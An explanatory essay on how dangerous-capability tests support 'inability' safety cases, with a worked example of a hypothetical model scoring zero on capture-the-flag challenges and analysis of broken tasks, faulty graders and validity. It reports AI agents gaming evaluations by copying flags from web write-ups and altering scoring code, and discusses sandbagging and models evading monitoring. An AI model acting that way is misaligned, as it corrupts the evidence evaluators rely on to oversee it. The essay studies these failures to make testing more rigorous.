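# Internal and External Validity of Dangerous-Capability Evaluations in Inability Arguments

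## Inability arguments and the tests behind them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, test them for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. If a model does badly enough on them, its developer may argue that it is safe to release because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the UK's AI Security Institute points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

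### Safety cases

The steps of an inability argument belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operating context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey the rules without thinking through how its plant might fail. With a safety case, the company has to convince a reviewer who presumes the system is unsafe. Nuclear operators, railways and makers of self-driving cars now write safety cases.

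A safety case has four parts. The scope states which system the case covers, who can use it and how, and how long the case holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, expert judgement, records of how the developer works) supports those claims. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. Their example objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No set of capability tests comes close to supporting a number that low. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use the qualitative objective "no unacceptable risk" instead, arguing that a figure would imply a rigour nobody has yet.

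In practice, developers tend to rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability above which they have said that further safeguards are required. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, every developer's published safety framework uses the tests in much the same way, to show whether a model has reached the threshold so that the developer can decide on safeguards. A safety case has to go further than the framework and justify the threshold itself.

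An inability claim is hard to check unless it defines the system, the setting and what the system supposedly cannot do. Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the risk of scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools and memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or within all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees. The case did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to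 write their own definition.

Safety cases also have critics in the industries that invented them. The usual complaint is that they give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and no easier to review, and a long document can hide both difficulties. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In his inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, an RAF Nimrod MR2, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for failures.

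### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, using the analogy of a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, and the developer likewise relies on monitoring, isolation and other restrictions. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber does not steal, and the developer likewise claims that the system behaves well even though it could do harm. In a deference argument, the head of a security firm gives her word that the diamond is safe. Here Clymer and colleagues have in mind a future in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

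A sound inability argument holds regardless of the model's circumstances. It still applies if the model is stolen or openly released, and whatever trick someone uses to get round its refusals. A control argument fails if a thief copies the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and runs them without the monitoring. A trustworthiness argument depends on the model's good behaviour continuing in situations that no tester thought of.

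Inability arguments become harder to make as AI systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate them strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence should fall as test scores approach the threshold, well before they cross it. In June 2026, Anthropic called its judgement on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. That same month, it still said that its weaker Claude Sonnet 5 could give limited help to people trying to make chemical and biological weapons.

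Even after a developer moves from arguing inability to arguing that its safeguards are sufficient, the new argument usually still includes some inability claim. For example, to show that monitoring will contain a model, the developer has to show that the model cannot evade the monitoring, and the evidence is again a set of tests that the model fails.

### Model M and the six premises

The developer of a hypothetical model, M, claims that M cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding software vulnerabilities, because M scored 0 in 300 runs.

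The terms come from the template by Goemans and colleagues for inability arguments about cyberattacks. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or an engineer, has some technical skill but little or no knowledge of security. A cybersecurity apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, or is a less-skilled hacker for hire. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks, so the claim is about a difference in skill, not in money or time. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a program that let an outsider get in, alter data or cause a breakdown. Uplift is what a person gains from the model over other available tools, but under the template, it counts only when it raises someone to a higher tier of attacker.

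Suppose the 300 runs were capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must use security skills to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to mark, since a program can check whether the string is right. So the developer has 300 marks of zero on puzzles, and wants to conclude something about what a person could do to real software. Clymer and colleagues set out what has to be true in between. In plain words, and with the question that each premise raises:

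1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has worked out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. For M the route is a non-expert who uses the model to look for flaws in, say, a water company's software. Has the team found the routes that matter, and does the capability threshold sit at the right height for them?
2. The red team has chosen proxy tasks, safe and gradable stand-ins, such that a system unable to do the tasks is also unable to follow the routes. Is finding a planted string enough like finding an unknown flaw in a working system?
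3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on worked examples. How many failures does it take to show this, and did the tasks and the scoring work properly?
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. The general name for this work, which also takes in prompts, tools and computing budget, is elicitation. Did the testers see the model's best, or only what came easily?
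5. The system will go on failing for the whole period of its use, while it learns and while people modify it. How long does the result keep, and how wide a safety margin does the developer need between the score that triggers action and the ability that would be dangerous?
6. The red team is a fair match in ingenuity for the users, and for the system itself. Would real people with the model in front of them find something that the testers missed?

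Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, instead ask separately whether the tasks cover every relevant ability and whether each task is realistic. This separation is useful because a developer can get one right and the other wrong. A broader division is between internal validity, whether a result is true of the test setting, and external validity, whether it holds outside that setting.

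However the argument is divided into premises, it needs all of them to hold. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities in future work. A rough calculation shows why that would be useful. If each of the six premises were 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. A developer who felt "fairly confident" in each premise could therefore have little confidence in the argument as a whole. The remaining 47% is the chance that at least one premise fails, not the chance that M is dangerous, since M might be harmless even if the argument fails.

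### Kinds of test

Four kinds of test supply most of the evidence.

Question sets, or benchmarks, work like a school exam, with fixed questions and an answer key. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* makes the same comparison. Benchmarks are quick to run and make models easy to compare, but they mostly measure knowledge.

In automated agent tasks, the model gets tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps towards a goal that a program can check. M's capture-the-flag runs are an example.

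In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker would. They can follow up on a promising answer, which automated tests usually cannot do, but their verdict is harder to reproduce.

Trials with human participants measure uplift directly. Researchers let one group use the model and limit a comparison group to other resources, then see how much better the first group does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives the example of people attempting steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen, some with a frontier model and some with web search alone.

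More realistic tests generally take more resources. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its report on capability assessments that automated tests often give an incomplete picture of a model's capabilities, while expert red-teaming and human trials take longer but reveal more about real-world risk. Developers therefore combine these methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated evaluations for biological risk alone.

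The developer of M has run only automated tests, which don't match the claim well. The claim is about a person working with M, but in the 300 runs M worked alone. A model that never finishes a challenge by itself might still explain an error message or suggest where to look next, and so help a data analyst continue when she would otherwise have given up. Goemans and colleagues still want automated tests alongside human trials, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent on top of the model, and the agent might do better than the same attacker typing questions into a chat window.

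### Why a failure tells less than a success

If M had found a single flag honestly, the developer would have known that M can solve at least that challenge. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the general point that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, while a failure sets no upper bound. A single success can mislead if the model guessed the answer to a multiple-choice question or saw a challenge's solution during training. But a flag is a hidden string that is next to impossible to guess, so one success is enough once the developer has ruled out exposure during training.

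Zero successes may mean that M lacks the ability, but they have other possible explanations. The challenge may have been broken and impossible to solve, or the scoring program may have rejected correct answers. M may have refused because the request looked like hacking, or it may have lacked a tool, a decent prompt or enough computing time. It may also be able to do the task only once in a thousand tries, in which case 300 were too few. A sufficiently advanced model might even fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

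How strongly a failed test supports a claim of inability depends on how often a model with the ability would also fail. Suppose that a model without the ability always fails, and that a model with it fails with probability q. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 1/q. If an able model would fail only one time in ten, the odds rise tenfold. If the scoring program rejects every correct answer, an able model is certain to fail, so q is 1 and the result provides no evidence, even after three hundred runs scored by the same program.

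In an older case, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Buffer overflows are flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. Barnett and Thiergart report that its score rose to 71% with one attempt per task and 100% with several. Treating the original 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have understated that ability by a factor of twenty.

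Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. This seems strictly right, but evaluations can still provide evidence of inability, especially when the margin of safety is wide. Clymer and colleagues illustrate such a margin with GPT-2, a 2019 model that nobody seriously worries will cause a catastrophe. Failure on much easier versions of a task is better evidence of inability than failure on the task itself, because any scaffolding technique the testers missed would have to improve performance far more for the model to succeed at the full task.

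A developer worried about misuse also does not need to know the model's maximum capability. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that for human misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, so in principle evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers. That standard is very demanding when the attacker is a hostile state. For M, the attacker is a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, and a competent team of testers could plausibly get more out of the model than she would, at least while her tools are no better than theirs.

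## What internal, external and construct validity mean

M's zeros record how it performed in 300 runs. Validity concerns how much we can infer from them about M's ability, or about what a data analyst could do with M. AI evaluators borrowed the concept from psychology and education research, where it already had several meanings, and not all evaluators use the same one.

### Classroom experiments and mental tests

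Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley made the distinction between internal and external validity standard in their 1963 guide to experiments in education. Suppose one class learns to read by a new method, another keeps the old one, and the first class ends up ahead. Internal validity concerns whether the new method caused the difference in that trial. The first class might instead have been ahead from the start, or its weakest pupils might have left before the final test. External validity concerns whether the method would also work for other pupils, in other schools, on another reading test. Campbell and Stanley treated internal validity as the minimum, since a finding that is false of the trial itself leaves nothing to generalise. They also saw that the two can conflict, because tight control makes a trial less like an ordinary classroom.

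Construct validity came from the study of mental tests. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how psychologists could justify a test of a construct, their term for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. There is no agreed measure to compare the test with, so the researcher has to derive predictions from a theory of the construct and check them against the scores. For example, if capture-the-flag scores measure skill at finding vulnerabilities, professionals should outscore beginners, and people who score well should also find more flaws in working software. If the scores depend mostly on typing speed, the exercise measures something other than that skill.

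In an influential 1989 chapter, Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. On this view, M's challenges are neither valid nor invalid in themselves. M's scores of zero might support "M cannot solve these challenges alone" without supporting "M is no use to a data analyst". Messick also distinguished two ways a test can measure its construct poorly. It may leave out part of the construct, as M's challenges would if none involved reading a large program. Or the scores may depend on something outside the construct, as when M finds the flag but loses the mark by typing it in the wrong format.

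From 1992 onwards, Michael Kane developed this view into a method of writing out every inference between the score and the decision, then testing the weakest. For M, the first inference is from an output to a mark of zero. The next are from 300 marks to M's results on any number of similar challenges, from those challenges to real software, and from real software to the decision to release. An inability argument set out as a safety case closely resembles what Kane had in mind.

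In 1979, Thomas Cook and Campbell combined the work on experiments and on mental tests in a scheme of four kinds of validity, which they refined with William Shadish in 2002. The fourth kind, besides internal, external and construct validity, is statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the numbers support the claimed effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies all four to trials with human participants. Suppose 100 data analysts use M to look for software flaws, another 100 use only web search, and the M group finds slightly more. Statistical conclusion validity is about whether chance could explain the gap. Internal validity is about whether access to M caused it, which becomes doubtful if people in the other group were secretly using a different chatbot. Construct validity is about whether finding flaws in an afternoon's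 exercise measures the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. External validity is about whether the result would hold for other people, other software and later versions of M.

The statistical part gets little attention in AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

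### How the terms entered AI evaluation

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) proposes that evaluations of general-purpose AI should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (other organisations can easily run them). It defines internal validity as the extent to which results "represent the truth in the evaluation setting" and do not come from methodological shortcomings. External validity is the extent to which results can stand in for the model's behaviour elsewhere. The paper gives Meta's tests of whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests as an example of poor external validity. Llama 3 is openly available and anyone can cheaply train its refusals away, so the tests are weak evidence about the risk from the model when other people use it.

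Campbell and Stanley used "internal validity" to describe claims about cause and effect, and that meaning still applies to a trial like the one with 200 analysts. M's 300 runs have no treatment or comparison group, so internal validity here means that the zeros are accurate. Readers of AI papers have to tell from the context which meaning is intended.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), again with Paskov as first author, collected practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation. The list of qualities no longer included portability. The same three qualities then appeared in European regulation.

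### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The Act does not explain what makes an evaluation good, but the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, does. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial online copy. Under Appendix 3.1, developers who sign the Code must evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the chapter equates with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

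According to the glossary, results are internally valid if they are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. Evaluations are externally valid if they are "suitably calibrated" so that their results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Both definitions closely follow Paskov and colleagues, who had named the Code's drafters among their intended readers.

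The glossary is much more helpful on internal validity than on external validity. For internal validity, it lists eleven kinds of evidence, including large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of what the model did, and measures to keep test data out of training. For external validity, it suggests documenting the test environment, how that environment differs from the real world, and how varied it is. A developer could do all of that and still not know whether the differences matter. For example, M's developer could accurately report that its puzzles are smaller than a water company's software, but a reviewer still wouldn't know what M could do to the water company.

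These requirements apply to the full risk assessment that a developer carries out before putting a model on the EU market, but not to the lighter tests that the Code prescribes along the way. A separate appendix covers elicitation and includes an instruction for developers to match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

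A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it has to do so by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on monitoring whether they follow the Code. The Code's validity requirements therefore also affect developers that never agreed to them, but only as a point of comparison.

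Nobody could enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act, according to the notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from December 2026, reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

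It is hard to predict how strictly the Office will read "internal validity" and "external validity". *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises current requirements for leaving developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare different developers' results.

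### Where construct validity belongs

The Code's glossary has no entry for construct validity. Whether that is a gap depends on a disagreement about the word.

Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity and describe it as how well the experimental setting suits the research claim. If they are right, the Code's requirement for external validity already covers it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell treat the two as separate, as does *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Under their definitions, a developer could meet the Code's requirements for internal and external validity with a test that measures the wrong ability.

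Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read the full record of what an AI agent did instead of relying on its score. They define internal validity as whether the score reflects the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, and external validity as whether that capability carries over to real use. They trace this distinction to Campbell and Stanley, but what they call internal validity is much closer to Cronbach and Meehl's construct validity.

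They also concede that the boundary between internal and external validity depends on what the test is supposed to measure. In their example, an agent taking a cybersecurity test runs out of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, before finishing. If the test is supposed to measure the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the token limit threatens internal validity. If it is supposed to measure one particular combination of model, software and budget, the score is accurate, and the limit is a problem of external validity.

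This seems right, and it means that a developer has to state its claim before anyone can classify the faults in its test. An inability argument is easiest to check if construct validity stays separate and each of the three kinds goes with a definite statement. For M, the statements are these:

- Internal validity: M cannot solve these challenges, even with the tools and money that its attacker would have.
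- Construct validity: solving these challenges draws on the same ability as finding vulnerabilities in software.
- External validity: what testers found with these challenges also holds for real attackers, for the systems they would choose, and for the months after release.

Separating the three kinds of validity matters because problems with each need different fixes. If a tool was broken, the developer can fix it and run the same challenges again. If the challenges measure the wrong ability, the developer needs different challenges, and repeating the old ones would not help. If it is unclear whether the results apply to real attackers and targets, the developer needs evidence from outside the test.

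### Reliability, reproducibility and ecological validity

Three other terms sound similar and are easy to confuse with these.

A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when someone repeats it. M's zeros are perfectly consistent, but they would be too if the scoring program rejected every correct answer.

Paskov and colleagues and the Code both use "reproducibility" to mean that someone using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Reproducibility lets outsiders check a developer's work, and an outsider with access to the code might well notice the faulty scoring program. But rerunning the program would only reproduce the fault. A developer that reports "an independent team obtained the same result" has shown that it described its test accurately, but not that the test was good.

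Ecological validity usually means that the test setting resembles the real one. (Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, used it more narrowly for how well a cue such as apparent size predicts a fact about the world such as distance.) Resemblance helps with external validity but does not guarantee it. Testers could build an exact replica of a water company's network and plant in it the one kind of flaw that M always overlooks. They could infer little from M's failure there about whether it would fail on another company's network. A test can also be quite unrealistic and still support a conclusion about the real world, as the third case below shows.

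### Four hard cases

Suppose M's developer goes back through the records of the 300 runs and finds some awkward ones.

In some runs a tool crashed when M asked to run a program, and M never recovered from the error. The test equipment caused the zero in these runs, so this is a fault of internal validity. Such faults are common. In many agent evaluations, according to Kirgis and colleagues, tool errors account for upwards of half of all failed tasks, and in one cybersecurity test researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A developer can't defend the zero by pointing out that tools crash in real life too, because an attacker with several weeks to spend would repair the tool.

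In other runs M hit a token limit. If the limit was $2 worth of tokens per challenge and the inability claim concerns an attacker with $1,000, the zeros leave most of her budget untested, so the limit is a fault of internal validity. M could do much better with the full budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cyberattack tests in which performance kept rising with token use up to 50 million tokens, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same amount. If the developer had let M spend the full $1,000, the limit would not have been a fault on the day of the test, but it could become a problem of external validity later, when the same $1,000 buys more tokens.

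The developer also notices that the puzzles are easier than real targets, because the programs are short and M was told that each one contained a flaw. This mismatch between the test and the world would weaken a claim that M is a good security tool, but it strengthens the inability claim. If M cannot find a flaw in 200 lines when told that one is there, it is unlikely to find one in 200,000 lines without being told. This argument works only if the puzzles are easier in every respect that matters. Puzzles often require clever tricks, whereas a neglected industrial system may still have its factory password. The real target would then be easier in that respect, and M's failure on the puzzle would not be evidence that it would fail on the target.

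In the last group of runs, M refused. It either wrote that it could not help with hacking or stopped working without giving a reason, and the scoring program recorded both as zero. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that both kinds of refusal lowered their estimates of models' cyber abilities. An inability argument has to hold with safeguards removed, so a refusal is not evidence for it, and counting a refusal as a failure is an error of internal validity. The same refusal would be evidence if the developer were instead arguing that M's safeguards work.

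### Why the direction of an error matters

The crash, the token limit and the refusal all make M look less able than it is. Other faults make a model look more able than it is. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in write-ups on the web, and agents that altered the code meant to score them.

An error that overstates ability causes a false alarm, so the developer delays a release or builds safeguards it did not need, which is expensive but not dangerous to the public. An error that understates ability may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without those safeguards. M scored zero, which no leaked answer or tampered score could have produced, so its developer can ignore the first kind of error. If M had scored 12% against a limit of 20%, the developer would have to look for both kinds, since a few leaked answers could hide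 the effect of a broken tool.

False failures are also harder to notice than false successes. A developer who hoped the model would fail has every reason to check the record of an unexpected success, but a false failure looks exactly like the result the developer wanted. Somebody therefore has to read the records of failed runs even when nothing about them seems wrong.

Habits from ordinary benchmarking can make this worse. People mostly use benchmarks to show how capable a model is, and the standard precautions, such as keeping test questions out of the training data, protect against inflated scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05, which also protects against false positives. With the same number of participants, the stricter level makes a real effect easier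 to miss, which is the worse mistake when the question is whether a model helps people do harm. The EU Code's safety chapter, by contrast, tells developers to give their evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates".

An inflated score can still weaken an inability claim if it belongs to the baseline the model is compared with. In the trial with 200 analysts, if the web-search group secretly uses another chatbot, its results improve and the apparent uplift from M shrinks. The same can happen when a developer compares two models. Under the Code, a developer does not need independent external evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model the developer has already judged acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than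 the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. If the earlier model's training data included some of the answers, its score would be too high, and a more capable new model could still meet this condition. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover such measurement errors but does not specify how wide it should be.

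## Faults inside the test: broken tasks, wrong scoring and leaked answers

Three hundred zeros in a row should make M's developer suspicious of the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators who see 0% across many trials to suspect broken tasks or a broken grader before concluding that the model is incapable. An easy first check is to submit the known solution to each challenge. If the scoring program rejects a known solution, no model could have passed that challenge.

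### Tasks nobody could complete

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failures against the full record of each run. The tasks were harmless ones on websites and in desktop software, but the scoring worked much as it does for M, with a script that checks the result and returns pass or fail. The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), because the grader rejected a job the agent had done in 16 runs and the task was broken in the other seven.

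Most of the broken tasks depended on the live web, where agents ran into search engines that didn't work and tests meant to keep bots out. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Tasks can also break after their designers have checked them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, stopped working because websites had changed since its release. This made agents' scores on the browser tasks 28% too low.

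A task may also be impossible because its instructions leave out something the grader requires. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to sort records, and the grader accepts only one order, which the instructions never mention. Wang and colleagues had an AI model look for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

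These percentages are rough. When people checked 56 of the major faults by hand, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. The method also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had found on their own. The safety benchmarks in the sample mostly don't test dangerous capabilities, so the 42.2% doesn't carry over directly to tests like M's. But Wang and colleagues trace many of the safety faults to complicated grading by AI judges or detailed rubrics, and some dangerous-capability tests need that kind of grading too.

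Faults classed as major in this audit could raise or lower a score, since they include graders that are too lenient. On balance, the faults seem to lower scores. After the flagged tasks were removed, average results rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading.

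Even when the tasks are sound, testers may be running a degraded copy of the model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that a model can lose ability when its host stores the weights at lower precision or formats the conversation wrongly. An overall score rarely reveals the problem. The guidance recommends doing a small trial run and comparing its results with those the developer published.

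### Graders that get it wrong

Graders reject correct work most often when a correct answer can take several forms. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, checks many answers by matching text. Dong and colleagues found that it had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, including one in which the agent had correctly listed the five required book recommendations. They found no errors in 24 runs of WorkArena, which looks up specific records in a database. M's challenges are closer to WorkArena, since each has exactly one correct string.

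A single scoring error can affect a whole benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17% too low.

Graders also accept work that should fail. In some tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. An agent that prints the entire database passes a few others, because the grader only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply. Evaluators can catch such faults by running an agent that does nothing, or one that gives deliberately wrong answers, and checking whether either scores above zero.

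Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit gives no rate for wrongly awarded passes. Wrongly awarded passes are less dangerous to an inability argument than wrongly recorded failures.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into a model's training data, inflates scores. Evaluators can look for it by comparing scores on published tasks with scores on similar unpublished ones, and can reduce it by keeping tasks private or replacing them regularly.

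A model can also find the answer during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes such cases from tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of one challenge from the web and submitted the flag printed in it. CAISI found three such instances for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models it tested.

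Cutting off internet access would stop M from looking up the answers, but it would create a new fault in the test. The data analyst in the inability claim has web access, and M would have it too if she used it. Without manuals and public lists of known flaws, M might fail at a task that she and M could complete together. Unpublished challenges avoid this problem because M can search the web without finding the answer.

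Cheating raises the score, but a developer shouldn't simply delete the runs in which it happened. A model that copies a flag from a blog has shown only that it can search. Breaking into the scoring server to read the flag doesn't solve the challenge either, but it is an attack on a computer system, which is close to what the test was meant to measure. The developer should count the attack against the inability claim and rerun the challenge with the hole closed.

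### Scores that changed when someone read the transcripts

Few of these faults are visible in an overall score, so Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read the logs, the full records of agents' runs. They read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks and leaderboards, then compared the problems they found with reports from government institutes and independent testing organisations. They sorted the problems into three classes: failures of internal validity, failures of external validity (both in their sense of the terms), and cases where the agent does something harmful on the way to its result, such as refunding a customer more than double the correct amount.

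Their most detailed example is the airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written company policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed a ticket's price but not its cabin. The score was the share of tasks that an agent completed on all five of five attempts. Averaged over 13 models, it was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), so the models were failing half of the benchmark almost regardless of their ability.

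The researchers began their search for faults with tasks that almost no agent passed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. The result therefore depends on whether the faults are real. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of those were among the 25, which is good evidence that most of the faults are real.

One objection to log analysis is that designers should build better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that even careful designers can't foresee everything an agent will do in a long task. Another objection is that logs are too long for people to read, so evaluators will hand them to AI models that make mistakes. Their reply is that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. That seems right, but in their study the AI models blamed the benchmark too readily. GPT-5 flagged 35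 airline tasks, and the human reviewers agreed with only 23 of them. AI models work better for choosing which logs people should read.

Safety testers already review transcripts on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own safety tests found faulty tools as well as refusals. The records have to be complete, though. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two AI readers found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

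### Sixty crashed runs

Suppose M's developer reads all 300 transcripts and finds that 60 runs ended when a tool crashed. Those 60 zeros aren't evidence about M's ability, so the developer could drop them and report 0 out of 240. In the worst case, M would have succeeded in all 60 if the tool had worked, and its score would have been 60 out of 300, or 20%.

Dropping the crashed runs is sound if the crashes were unrelated to how well M was doing. For example, if the testing server restarted every night and killed whatever was running, the surviving 240 runs are a fair sample of the 300, and the developer has only lost a fifth of its data.

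Now suppose the tool that crashed was a debugger, a program for examining other programs as they run, and that M opened it only after finding a suspicious piece of code. M got that far in 75 of the 300 runs, and the debugger crashed in 60 of those and worked in 15. If M with a working debugger would find the flag in an average of one in ten such runs, and never in the other 225, its true success rate is 7.5 in 300, or 2.5%.

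If crashes had struck at random, a model with a 2.5% success rate would have had about a 0.2% chance (0.975^240) of scoring zero in the remaining 240 runs. But only 15 of those runs gave M any chance of success, and the probability that all 15 failed is about 21% (0.9^15). A developer who assumed that the crashes were random would think the zeros multiplied the odds against such a model by more than 400, when they actually multiply them by about five.

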